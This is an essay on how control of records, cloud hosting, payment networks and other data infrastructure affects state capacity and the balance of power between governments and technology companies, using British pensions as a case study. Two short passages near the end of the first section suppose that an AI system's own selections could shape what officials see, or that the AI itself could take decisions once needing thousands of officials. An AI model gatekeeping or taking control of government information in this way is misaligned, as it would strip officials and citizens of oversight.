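# How control of data and information access shapes state capacity and political power

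## What governments need to know, and how others can interfere with it

State capacity is a government's ability to do what it decides to do, such as raise taxes, deliver services and enforce the law. This takes information. Tax offices need to know who earned what, pension offices need to know who has reached pension age, and police need to know who is wanted. Governments once kept such information in their own registers. Much of it now sits in databases that private companies, some of them foreign, help to run, and officials have begun to use AI systems to sort it. This raises the questions of how much a government can still do once it loses access to its information, and what power another party gains by controlling that access.

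### State capacity, information capacity and legibility

Hanson and Sigman's *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* divides state capacity into three parts. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Coercive capacity is the ability to keep order, defend borders and enforce the law. Administrative capacity is the ability to develop policy, run public services and regulate commerce. All three involve information. Hanson and Sigman point out that a state must reach people and keep records on them in order to tax them, and they list data collection and record keeping among the requirements of good administration. Police work also needs records. In September 2025, the UK government began replacing its Police National Computer with a new central data service for police forces.

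*State capacity*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, responds to the complaint that scholars have stretched the term until it means nothing. Part of the problem is circularity, since a researcher who measures capacity by how much tax a state collects cannot then use capacity to explain why it collects so much. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) instead defines capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) formalises this as the effect of policies on the behaviour a government hopes to change, an effect that varies with the resources the government can deploy. Because nobody can observe a causal effect directly, Brambor and colleagues set out to measure resources. They chose information because a government can use it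 across policy areas, and because it is useful to leaders with quite different aims.

Information capacity is a state's ability to collect, store and use reliable information about its territory, people and economy. Brambor and colleagues built an index of it for 85 states from 1789 onwards, using five indicators: a regular census, a civil register, a population register, a statistical agency and a published statistical yearbook. The index covers only things a state sets up for itself, so it is little help in assessing a state that keeps excellent registers on computers someone else owns.

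Legibility is a closely related idea, and some writers use the two terms almost interchangeably. A population or territory is legible to the extent that officials have recorded it in a standard form they can read and act on. The political scientist James C. Scott made the word famous, and in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) he explained it using a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, a name several other towns use for their own roads to Durham. Locals can manage with these names but an ambulance dispatcher can't, so state maps call the road Route 77. Surnames have a similar history. When Florence surveyed its subjects for tax in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the lesser towns and a tenth in the countryside.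 This pattern fairly closely matches how far the Florentine state reached.

The problem persists in digital records. Staff at Britain's benefits ministry can enter a claimant's address in several formats, so the ministry cannot always tell that two entries refer to the same place. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that this makes it harder to match different records for the same person, according to Civil Service World's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP’s fraud strategy, NAO warns*.

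### One pension payment, layer by layer

A modern government office needs data infrastructure to get and use information, and this infrastructure can be thought of as layers. Records hold the facts, and identity systems tie each fact to the right person. Networks carry the data to computers, which the government may own or rent from a cloud company. Software turns the data into decisions and payments, and AI models now do some of the reading and sorting. If one layer fails, the others can become useless.

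The British State Pension goes to 13.2 million people and averages £210.73 a week, according to Actuarial Post's *State Pension progress for women but vulnerabilities exist* (2026). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the pension and works out each person's entitlement starting from their National Insurance record, the history of their contributions. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, owns the system that holds this record. If the tax authority could not or would not supply it, DWP could not work out new awards. Pensions already in payment would presumably continue, since DWP stores existing awards itself.

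Her National Insurance number links the contributions to her, and DWP keeps her basic personal details in its Customer Information System, which runs on ageing products from Oracle, an American software company. DWP staff could block her record tomorrow. Oracle could interfere by withdrawing support and upgrades, but DWP would feel the effects over months or years.

Officials can make errors when they calculate an award, even without outside interference. Computer Weekly's *Legacy, unautomated IT was root cause of human error in pensions underpayment* reported that, as of 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions calculated pensions on a system dating from 1988 and kept case files on another from 2006. Caseworkers looked up facts in one system and copied them by hand into the other. The National Audit Office blamed this arrangement, and complicated rules that few staff fully understood,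 for the underpayment of up to 134,000 pensions, which would cost £1.053 billion to put right.

CAM also runs on Oracle products. A Contracts Finder (2023) notice records a £750,000 contract to test the system on Oracle's cloud. In November 2025 an Oracle executive announced that DWP had moved its pension customer-management platform from its own premises to Oracle's cloud. *DWP Digital Modernises UK Pension Services with Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* (Rees, 2025) does not name the platform, but it is presumably CAM. DWP still owns the files, but they are now on Oracle's computers, which Oracle could switch off. A telecoms operator whose lines connect DWP's offices to those computers could also cut off access, at least temporarily.

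If the nurse writes in to report a new address, AI software sorts the letter by topic. It processes about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day, and also picks out people who may need urgent help, for instance because a letter mentions suicide. According to the official description of the software, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the letters belong to the department (DWP), most of the developers came from the consultancy Accenture, Amazon hosts the platform, and the language model is Facebook's BART. Amazon could stop the service, but Facebook's parent company probably could not, because BART is free to download and DWP runs its copy without an internet connection. The software is not used to decide whether anyone gets a pension, and the older ways of handling casework remain in place.

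In the last step, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends a file of payments through Bacs, a bank-to-bank payment system. Vocalink, which Mastercard owns, runs the infrastructure and, by its own count in Mastercard's *Pay.UK and Vocalink extend contracts securing continuity for UK payments systems*, processes 98% of the country's state benefits. Either Vocalink or the nurse's own bank could stop the payment. If the Bacs file is late, DWP has a contingency service that converts it for Faster Payments, a quicker system. But Vocalink also runs the infrastructure for Faster Payments, and in 2022 it won the contract for the conversion. The service also needs a sponsor bank to settle the funds, and DWP's contract notice, *DWP Payment Contingency Service* (2022), shows a single bidder for that role, HSBC. The backup protects pensioners well against a late file but much less well against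 problems at Vocalink.

### Five kinds of interference

The pension can go wrong in several ways that differ in who notices and how soon.

- Loss by accident destroys information or cuts it off without anyone intending it, as a fire at a South Korean government data centre did in 2025.
- Denial means stopping a government from reaching information or a service it relies on: a cloud company suspends a ministry's account.
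- Observation means reading a government's information without its consent, which was presumably the aim when, by the count in Zhang (2026), in *From Sovereignty to Control*, hackers linked to China got into at least 20 Canadian government networks in four years.
- Alteration changes the information itself: an intruder edits the bank details on a pension record, and the money arrives on time in the wrong account.
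- Gatekeeping means deciding which information reaches a decision-maker, in what order and in what form, without holding the formal power to decide: an adviser leaves the awkward report out of the minister's folder.

Accidents and denial of access are usually obvious. If pensions failed to arrive, thirteen million people would notice. But someone can observe a government's data for years while every service runs normally, and any harm comes from what the observer does with the knowledge. Alteration is worse in one respect, because officials keep acting in good faith on false records.

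Gatekeeping is the oldest of the five and probably the hardest to prove, because every large organisation has to filter what reaches the top. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound takes an example from the film *Witness*, in which a detective tries to find an Amish boy using a telephone directory. He gets nowhere because the Amish have no telephones and many share the same few surnames. He needs what Scott calls a "local tracker", an insider willing to share what they know, but that person could manipulate him because he has no independent source. DWP's letter-sorting software creates a very mild form of the same dependence. It draws up a daily list of people who may be in danger, and staff who rely on the list will not see a name that is missing from it. The ordinary casework process still deals with every letter, so staff can also find cases that way.

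### Owning data, holding it and being able to use it

A government can legally own data while another party physically holds it and a third has the practical means to use it. The scanned letters come close to this. DWP owns them, Amazon's machines hold them during sorting, and a joint DWP and Accenture team keeps the software working.

A government that owns and holds its data may still depend on a supplier to upgrade the system that stores it. Before the pension case files moved to the cloud, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had the legal right to them and had the equipment on its own estate. DWP nevertheless stated in its notice *PTP CAM Implementation services* (2024) that only Oracle could upgrade the system and that there was "no reasonable alternative or substitute". It used nearly the same words in *HHT Affinity Group 1 and 3* (2024), a notice covering the Customer Information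 System. Both statements may overstate the dependence, because DWP was justifying contracts it had given Oracle without competition, which the rules allow only where no other supplier will do. The notices also concern upgrades, and DWP could use its files from day to day.

A company that stores encrypted files without the key cannot read them. Zhang, who writes for a think tank critical of plans to require domestically owned "sovereign" clouds, argues that who holds the keys therefore matters more than where the servers are. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities order companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data wherever they store it. Other countries make similar demands. For example, an Ontario court ordered the French company OVHcloud, through its Canadian subsidiary, to disclose data that it stored in France. A company that receives such an order cannot hand over readable text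 if it has no means to decrypt the data.

Encryption keys protect a government's data from observation, but not from denial of access. A cloud company that cannot read any pension files can still shut down the servers that hold them. To guard against this, a government needs a second copy that it can run elsewhere, which Zhang treats separately as structural control.

### Who might gain control

The most familiar example of a party that might interfere with the information a government needs is an outside organisation. This could be a company, such as Oracle or Vocalink, or a foreign state, which may act through a company under its jurisdiction.

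Control may also pass to a faction inside the government. In *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, Alston and Carugati warn against treating the state as a single actor, because it consists of legislators, courts, agencies and officials whose aims often conflict. A security service or a leader's inner circle could take over records that the rest of the government needs, even though the state would still formally hold them. At present, different ministries hold the nurse's contribution records and her pension award, which inconveniences caseworkers but also means that neither ministry alone has all the information.

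The remaining candidate is an AI system, though the real actor is usually the company or faction using it. An AI system counts as a separate case when its own selections shape what officials see or do in ways that nobody chose. British pensions are far from that case. In *Social Security Benefits* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that it does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment. In a later answer, *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said that the department automates decisions in some areas and that claimants can ask for a human to review them. The two answers are compatible because a decision can be automated without AI.

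The state can also punish companies it depends on. Vocalink could halt nearly every benefit payment in the country, but it is regulated by the Bank of England. The Independent reported that the regulator fined Vocalink for failing to comply fully with one of the Bank's directions, the first time it had fined a firm of this kind.

Scholars, officials and AI researchers disagree about how to interpret arrangements like these. One question is whether a government that lost its records would soon be unable to tax and police, or whether its money, staff and soldiers would keep it functioning. They also disagree about how long it would need to get a working replacement, and whether it could keep operating until then. Another question is whether the owner of a system that a state cannot do without has more power than the state, which can fine the owner, pass laws against it and ultimately seize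 its property. AI raises the further question of whether these answers change when a small group, or the AI system itself, can make decisions that once needed the cooperation of thousands of officials. And if it is dangerous for one person or body to control the data, they disagree about whether a government can divide that control and still pay pensions on time.

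## The view that information is the foundation of state power

Several of the best-known writers on the state would expect a government that lost its records to weaken badly, even if it kept its laws, soldiers and right to give orders. Their reasoning is that an order has little effect unless officials know whom it applies to and where to find them.

### Command and reach

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone's head cut off, provided the person is at hand. Chinese emperors in theory owned all of China and could do as they liked with anyone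 in it, but they had trouble reaching most of their subjects. Modern democracies have less despotic power but more infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot simply kill or expropriate their opponents, yet the state can tax people's income at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

Mann's list of infrastructural powers includes the ability to store and instantly recall "a massive amount of information about all of us". It also includes literacy, coinage, common weights and measures, and fast transport and communications. Most of these are ways of recording or moving information, so it is fair to count him as a supporter of the view, though he doesn't rank information above the rest.

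France's absolute monarchs had extensive authority but limited ability to enforce it. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) cites the historian James Collins, who found that people often did not pay the main direct land tax and that no community paid more than a third of its assessment. The crown made up the shortfall by selling offices, forcing loans and, worst of all, billeting soldiers on communities, which often ruined the towns. In Scott's view, the crown had little choice because it lacked the information to match taxes to what people could afford.

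Russia had the same problem much later. Tsarist officials requisitioned grain and draft animals during the First World War without knowing what a reasonable demand would be, so they ruined some farmers while others hoarded. The Bolsheviks then requisitioned grain with little more knowledge. Both governments were willing to use force, but they still did not know which farmers had grain.

### How officials made land and people legible

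Officials knew so little partly because local ways of recording things suited local people. A *pinte* was 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. In the Russian village of Novoselok, a household might farm ten or fifteen separate strips of land, which the villagers redistributed from time to time as families grew or shrank. The villagers found this simple, but a tax official from the capital could not tell who owed tax on which strip.

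Communities also had good reason to hide information from the state. Local officials understated population and acreage and exaggerated storm damage to keep down taxes and conscription. The French king's ministers had to rely on nobles and clergy to interpret local conditions, and these advisers used their position to their own advantage. Standard records gave ministers a way to learn about local conditions without depending on them.

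The most important land record was the cadastral map, a survey of every landholding, drawn to scale and linked to a register naming an owner for each numbered plot. An official who has never seen the village can use it to send out tax bills. Standard measures helped governments manage food supplies, since a minister who can compare grain prices between regions has a better chance of acting before a shortage causes a riot. Scott writes that such simplifications "greatly enhanced state capacity", because they allowed governments to target taxes, conscription, public-health measures, political surveillance and poor relief much more precisely.

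A state may already need to be strong to map its land, in which case the map can't be the whole foundation of its strength. French nobles and clergy blocked a proposal for a national land survey in 1679, and Scott offers a rule of thumb that mapping came earlier and went further where a powerful state faced a weak society. Napoleonic France had its map well before England did, and conquerors often mapped a colony before their own country. Brambor and colleagues accept that causation runs both ways, describing the modern census as both a consequence of growing political power and a means of increasing it.

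### A model of tax evasion

A small model shows how much can depend on one set of records. Suppose a taxpayer owes a tax *T* and is deciding whether to conceal it. Let *p* be the chance that the tax office detects the concealment, and *f* the fine as a share of the tax. If the office misses it, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the taxpayer keeps *T*. If the office detects it, the taxpayer pays the tax after all plus a fine of *fT*, and so ends up *fT* worse off than an honest person. The average gain from concealment is therefore

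(1 − *p*)*T* − *pfT* = *T*(1 − *p*(1 + *f*)).

A plumber paid in cash and an employee face the same law and the same fine, which in this example equals the tax owed, *T* (*f* = 1). The plumber reports his own income, and the tax office has nothing to compare his figure with unless an auditor happens to pick him. If his chance of detection is *p* = 0.05, he gains 0.9*T* on average by concealing his income. The employee and her employer both report her wage, so a computer can flag any mismatch. If her chance of detection is *p* = 0.95, concealment costs her 0.9*T* on average.

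Suppose a million employees each owe £5,000 in tax and care only about money. While employers report wages, nobody conceals income and the government collects £5 billion. Then a fire destroys the wage records, employers cannot send new ones, and *p*, the chance of being caught, falls to 0.05, so everyone conceals their income. Auditors catch 50,000 people, who each pay £10,000 in tax and fines, and the government collects £500 million. Revenue has fallen by 90%, although the tax code and the number of police officers and auditors have not changed.

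The government could try to make up for the missing records with more audits or larger fines. Concealment stops being profitable once the probability of detection, *p*, exceeds 1/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the fine as a multiple of the tax evaded. This threshold is one half when the fine equals the tax. Raising *p* from 0.05 to one half would take ten times as many audits, even if every audit detected all concealment. Alternatively, the government could leave *p* at 0.05 and raise the fine to more than 19 times the tax. Someone who evaded £5,000 in tax would then owe a fine of over £95,000, which most people could not pay.

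The 90% is an illustration and almost certainly too high as a forecast. Many people pay out of honesty or habit, and a real government would ask employers to send the figures again, so much depends on substitution time, the time the government needs to get a working replacement. The basic contrast does hold in practice. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish audit experiment that found evasion close to zero on income reported by third parties and substantial on self-reported income.

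A more serious limit of the model is that it gives no reason to think that records matter more than enforcement, although it does support the claim that a tax state needs its records. A fine deters people only if the state can collect it. Suppose the employer records survive, but the courts and bailiffs can collect money from only one in twenty of the evaders the tax office detects. An evader's chance of paying the fine is then 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 0.05, and revenue collapses as it did after the fire.

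### From taxes to soldiers, pensions and arrests

Brambor and colleagues do make the stronger claim. In a 2016 version of their paper, they call information "the most important" of the resources that states use, though another version opens with the milder "one of the most important". They argue that information is useful across policies and to different leaders, and that it also shows how far a state extends. A treasury and a large civil service can sit entirely in the capital, whereas reliable information about villages requires a presence in the villages. This seems a good reason to use information as a measure of state capacity, but a weaker reason to think that information produces that capacity, which may come mostly from the officials in the villages.

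The same reasoning applies to other things states do, such as conscription, which strengthens the case. Here the burden a man hopes to escape is military service, and *p* is the chance that the army notices he has not turned up. To notice, the army needs a list of men of the right age and some idea of where they live. Scott mentions that the nineteenth-century Prussian state recorded the age and sex of people who moved in or out of the country, but not their religion or race, because it wanted to keep track of possible draft dodgers. An army without such a list can still seize men in the street, but only those it happens to find.

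Benefits differ from taxes because the claimant wants the state to find her. The benefits office has to check her identity, her eligibility, and whether it is already paying her. Without records, it can either pay nearly everyone who applies or make genuine claimants wait while it investigates. More police would not help much with either problem. In this respect, a welfare state may depend more on its records than a state that only taxes and fights wars.

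Good records let a state use less force. Police who have them can go to one door instead of searching the whole street or punishing people as a group. Group punishment was the usual response when a community failed to deliver the sum required under the old collective taxes. But records don't provide all the information a state needs. According to work on civil war by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, cited by Brambor and colleagues, successful counter-insurgency depends on knowing about "goings-on at the local level". A census won't reveal who is hiding weapons, so the government needs people who are willing to talk to it.

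### Whose power the records serve

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that bureaucratic administration means "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". Officials have technical training, and on the job they accumulate facts and files that outsiders cannot easily get. Weber therefore thought that a permanent official would usually get his way in the long run against a minister who was not a specialist. In a passage Harper's published in *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009), he adds that every bureaucracy tries to strengthen its position by keeping its knowledge and intentions secret, and that it naturally prefers a badly informed parliament.

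Weber also observed that after a revolution or an enemy occupation, the machinery of administration normally keeps running for the new rulers as it did for the previous government. He wrote that "the question is always who controls the existing bureaucratic machinery". On this account, good records make a state powerful but do not determine who will use the power. In Weber's model of bureaucracy, officials do not own their equipment and must account for its use to the organisation that provides it. He knew that precise administration depended on the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. When a modern ministry rents its computers, their outside owner might also control the administrative machinery.

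Mann argues that virtually no technique of infrastructural power, including the tools of information, belongs necessarily to the state. Scribes in the city-states of Mesopotamia developed writing to keep accounts in temple storehouses, and it later supported the first empires. By around 1000 BC, alphabets and parchment had made writing easier. Traders, village priests and small trading peoples were using it, and their power came to rival that of the empires. Statistics similarly began as a tool of government and spread to large companies. Mann distinguishes the state by its central authority over a territory. General Motors, for example, controlled the assembly of cars but did not rule the land around Detroit. A company with better records than the government has one of the means of ruling, but it still lacks that territorial authority.

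Citizens can also use the state's information against it. Brambor and colleagues note that the first American census, in 1790, was meant to divide seats in Congress fairly, and that many early supporters of the British census hoped statistics would guard against government corruption. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on Mann's ideas, argues more generally that rulers can turn infrastructural power to despotic ends, especially in wartime, but that this power also gives firms and civil society groups ways to contest the state's actions.

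### What simplified records leave out

Scott fits less easily in this group, because most of his book is about states that made society legible and then did terrible damage. His first example is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony worked out tables that predicted how much saleable wood a standard tree would yield. They then reshaped real forests to match the tables, clearing dead wood and undergrowth and replacing mixed woodland with rows of conifers of the same age, often Norway spruce. The first crop, which might take eighty years to mature, was a great success, but later crops did worse because the clearing had removed much of the wildlife that helped to build the soil. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

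Scott thinks Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers failed for a similar reason. Any working farm or town relies on practical knowledge that nobody has written down, which he calls *mētis*, after the ancient Greek word. Workers can often stop a factory without striking by following the rulebook exactly. A planner who sees only the official records will leave this practical knowledge out of the plan, and may forbid people to use it.

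People also change their behaviour to suit the records. France taxed houses by their doors and windows from the 1790s until 1917, so peasants built houses with as few openings as they could. The government recovered the money by raising the rate, but the damage to rural health lasted for more than a century. In Russia, some peasants registered consolidated farms but kept working their old strips.

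If state capacity is the strength of the link between a policy and its intended outcome, then how much a record adds to it depends on the outcome. A tax office needs to know who owns a field and roughly what it yields, but it can ignore the mushrooms, frogs and bedding straw that the family also gets from it. Crude records are good enough for raising money or finding recruits, but they are a poor guide to making the field more productive. They may also let a government impose the same mistake on every village at once.

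Scott calls simplified records "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft" and does not conclude that states should do without them. He thinks they lead to full disaster only when combined with an uncritical faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian government willing to impose its plans by force, and a society too weak to resist. Without these conditions, he would weigh the benefits of a particular state intervention against its harms.

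His warning is also little comfort to a government that has lost its records. Villagers would still know who held which land, since they never relied on a cadastral map for that, and officials could recover much of this knowledge by asking them. But villagers who expected to be taxed on their answers would have a reason to withhold or misstate what they knew.

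## Two views on whether infrastructure owners or states have the upper hand

A company that runs the network carrying every tax payment could cost a state nearly all of its revenue, at least for a while, whereas villagers who lie about a field cost it only a little. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much such a company could gain from this. Some think that whoever runs the infrastructure has power over everyone who depends on it. Others think that a state will nearly always prevail over a company, because the state can change the law, seize property, prosecute managers, buy from someone else and, in the end, use force.

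### How networks produce hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gave the first view its best-known theory, which starts from the shape of networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. In most large networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest, partly because newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many. If a bank with 50 ties attracts ten new links for every one that goes to a bank with 5, the gap between them grows. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, so a rival to an established hub, even one with a better product, has to persuade many users to switch at once.

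SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, became a hub in this way. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York developed its own messaging system, and its competitors worried about depending on it. A group of European and American banks therefore founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973, with headquarters near Brussels to keep it out of the rivalry between New York and London. The banks came to depend on SWIFT instead. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT had a monopoly and must open its network to more institutions, which then came to rely on it too. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

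The internet developed hubs, although its designers wanted a network in which no node mattered more than any other. About 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of these cables near Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down.

### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman describe two ways to use a hub. One is the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else. Whoever controls a hub can observe the messages that pass through it, and others find it hard to communicate without using it. The other is the chokepoint effect, the ability to shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, sums up the result as a "bargaining advantage" over others in the network.

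Neither effect is new. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that supported international trade and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

In this theory, power goes mostly to states. Businesses build hubs to make money, and governments with authority over the hubs then use them for other purposes. To do this, a government needs legal or physical control of the hub, plus domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. As of 2019, Farrell and Newman thought the United States and its allies could watch and cut off users of the financial messaging system if they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could watch users without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

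That second limit has since loosened, at least for cloud computing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle stopped taking new Russian business but kept serving their existing customers there. According to *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* (Duffy 2026), the US Treasury forced them to drop those customers too in June 2024. Washington's decision hurt Russia more than the one made by the companies that owned the infrastructure. Russia needs about 30,000 new data-centre racks a year but was forecast to add only 4,600 in 2025.

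So the theory explains well why a country should worry about depending on foreign hubs, but it gives much less reason to think that a hub's owner can coerce its own government.

### Technology companies as rivals to the state

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, makes the bolder claim that companies hold this power themselves. In 2021 he wrote that the largest technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space (quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*). He called the resulting order "technopolar", by analogy with a bipolar world dominated by two states. As one example, he noted that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, technology companies acted against those they held responsible without any government asking them to.

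Bremmer (2025) argues in *The Technopolar Paradox* that these companies have since become more powerful because governments now depend on their data centres, satellites and security software. His leading example is Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink's satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack. He thinks AI strengthens the companies further, since only a few have the computing power, data and engineers to build advanced systems, and regulators cannot keep up. Governments passed laws against the companies in 2022, but in his view these "did little to dent Big Tech's control".

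"Sovereignty" seems too strong a word for most of this. A company that refuses to provide a service to a government can block whatever the government wanted to do with it, which may matter enormously in a war. But the company cannot tax the country's citizens or jail its ministers. Bremmer's evidence shows only that companies can refuse governments.

### Why states might keep the upper hand

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer in 2021 that states were more likely to prevail. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces the core of his argument. He argues that companies have limited liability, legal personality and protection from lawsuits over what their users post only because governments grant them. States decide when to fight, and citizens in nearly every country are willing to risk their lives when they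 do. In an emergency, people turn to their government rather than to the head of Apple.

Walt also points to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which could not buy the chips it needed after the United States blocked the sales. This is good evidence that a state can cripple even a very large company. It is equally good evidence for Farrell and Newman's view, because the United States could do this only by controlling a chokepoint in the supply of chips.

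Daniel Drezner, who edited a book on weaponised interdependence, does not think weaponised interdependence makes companies into states. *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, which he wrote shortly after Musk bought Twitter in 2022, calls the idea "bonkers". Musk had needed Saudi money for the purchase, had promised to follow European rules on online content and seemed anxious to stay on good terms with China. Drezner thinks people underestimate how much capital depends on the state, whereas Marxists emphasise the state's dependence on capital.

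He later added, in an essay for the collection by Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), *Oligarchic sovereignty*, that the largest economies tend to stay on top longer than the largest companies. None of the ten most valuable companies of 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from the 2000 list was. The ten largest economies of 2000 were all still in the top ten for economies. The comparison is striking but has little bearing on a government that has just lost its payment system. That government has to get through the next month, and it won't help much that the supplier may be a minor company by 2050.

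### China and its technology companies

Those who think states have the upper hand usually give China as their main example. In late 2020 the authorities stopped Ant Group, the financial company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, from selling its shares to the public. On 24 December they raided Alibaba, and in April 2021 the market regulator fined it for punishing merchants who also sold on rival sites. Fortune's *Who will Beijing regulators target after Alibaba, Ant* (2021) put the fine at $2.8 billion, or 4% of the company's domestic sales for a year. Alibaba also had to report on its compliance for three years, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The company responded with an open letter thanking the regulators for their "critical oversight", according to The Star's *Record Alibaba fine shows China’s big tech can’t fight back* (2021).

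Control of data did not protect Ant from the Chinese government. Its payment service, Alipay, had records on a vast number of customers. In *China's big tech 'rectification' continues*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang told The Standard that these records were Ant's major competitive advantage. The authorities still made Ant restructure, and they ended their campaign in 2023 by fining it nearly $1 billion.

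The campaign also hurt China's economy. Lilian Zhang's *Timeline*, published by the South China Morning Post, reports that it wiped trillions of dollars off the value of Chinese technology companies and badly weakened one of the economy's most dynamic sectors. A government that needs growth may not be willing to accept such losses. Bradford (2026), in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order*, thinks this is why many governments hesitate to rein in their technology companies, which they increasingly depend on for growth and security.

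Bremmer accepts the Chinese case and now describes a world divided between a China where the state has total control over technology companies and an America where the companies increasingly shape policy. The two sides disagree about how far the Chinese example applies elsewhere. Alibaba's managers, staff and main market were all in China, and the party faced no independent court or opposition that could have stopped it. A small democracy that tried the same thing on an American cloud company could raid only the company's local office. Alibaba also never threatened to cut off the government, so the case tests only whether a state can punish a company, not whether it can survive being cut off by one.

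### The dispute as a bargain

A simple model can show where the two views part. Suppose the owner of a system threatens to withdraw it unless the government makes some concession. Let *L* be the government's loss for each day without the system and *S* the substitution time in days. If the daily loss stays the same until the replacement works, the damage from denial is

*D* = *L* × *S*.

Withdrawal also costs the owner something. It loses revenue *R* from the government and perhaps from other customers who take fright. The government may also retaliate. If *q* is the chance that it manages to do so and *P* is the cost of the punishment to the owner, the owner's expected cost is

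*C* = *R* + *qP*.

A government that considers only its losses will concede if it would lose less than *D* by conceding. It will take the threat seriously only if the owner would gain more than *C* from the concession, since otherwise the owner would risk more than it could gain. If the owner would gain about as much from the concession as the government would lose, the threat can work only when *D* is greater than *C*.

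An office suite, the software used for email and documents, can serve as an example with invented numbers. Losing it would cost the government £10 million a day in wasted staff time, and officials would need 30 days to get a tolerable alternative running, so *D* is £300 million. The owner would lose £400 million in revenue and face a 50% chance of a £2 billion punishment, so *C* is £1.4 billion. No concession is therefore both worth the risk to the owner and cheap enough for the government to accept.

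Now take a satellite network with no equal, which the army uses in a war. Losing it would cost £50 million a day, and a replacement would take 1,000 days to build and launch, so *D* is £50 billion. If the owner's costs are unchanged, *C* is still £1.4 billion. The owner could demand anything between those two figures. The table adds two variations on the satellite case, also with invented numbers.

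| Case | Loss per day | Substitution time | Damage to the government | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | £10m | 30 days | £300m | £1.4bn |
| Satellite network | £50m | 1,000 days | £50bn | £1.4bn |
| Satellite network that the government can seize and run within 10 days | £50m | 10 days | £500m | £1.4bn |
| Satellite network whose foreign owner the government cannot punish | £50m | 1,000 days | £50bn | £0.4bn |

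Seizure removes the owner's advantage completely, but only if the government can reach the ground stations and find engineers to run them. If the owner is foreign, the government may be unable to do either. This probably explains much of the disagreement between Walt and Bremmer. Walt's examples are mostly of powerful states dealing with companies they can reach, while Ukraine had no practical way to punish Starlink's owner.

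Both sides can agree that governments would suffer while a vital system was down and that owners want to be paid. They disagree most about *S* and *q*. Bremmer thinks that only a few companies can supply the most important systems, which makes *S* long, and that governments rarely manage to discipline them, which makes *q* small. Walt and Drezner expect states to be able to punish companies when it matters. Someone who thinks states can usually buy elsewhere is assuming a short *S*.

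Market share can be a misleading guide to *S*. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) compares medical masks with rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China. When China restricted exports, shops ran out, but masks were plentiful again by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Masks had a substitution time of months, so China could not have gained much by withholding them for long. China also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, but a typical mining project takes nine years to start producing.

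Rare earths are also a real example of a large gap between *D* and *C*. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30% of the supply of one of these elements, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. Even if China gave up all these exports, that damage would be over 170 times its lost sales. Retaliation would add to China's costs, but it would have to be enormous to close the gap.

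The model leaves out several things. It multiplies a constant daily loss by the number of days, which may be badly wrong in either direction, since a government can lose a war in a week while pensioners can often manage through a few days of disruption. A billion pounds also matters much less to a large state than to most companies. The party that orders a denial may not be the one that bears the loss. The American cloud companies chose to keep their existing Russian customers, as one would expect of owners that would lose the revenue. The US Treasury would not lose that revenue, so it could make a threat that the companies would not have made themselves.

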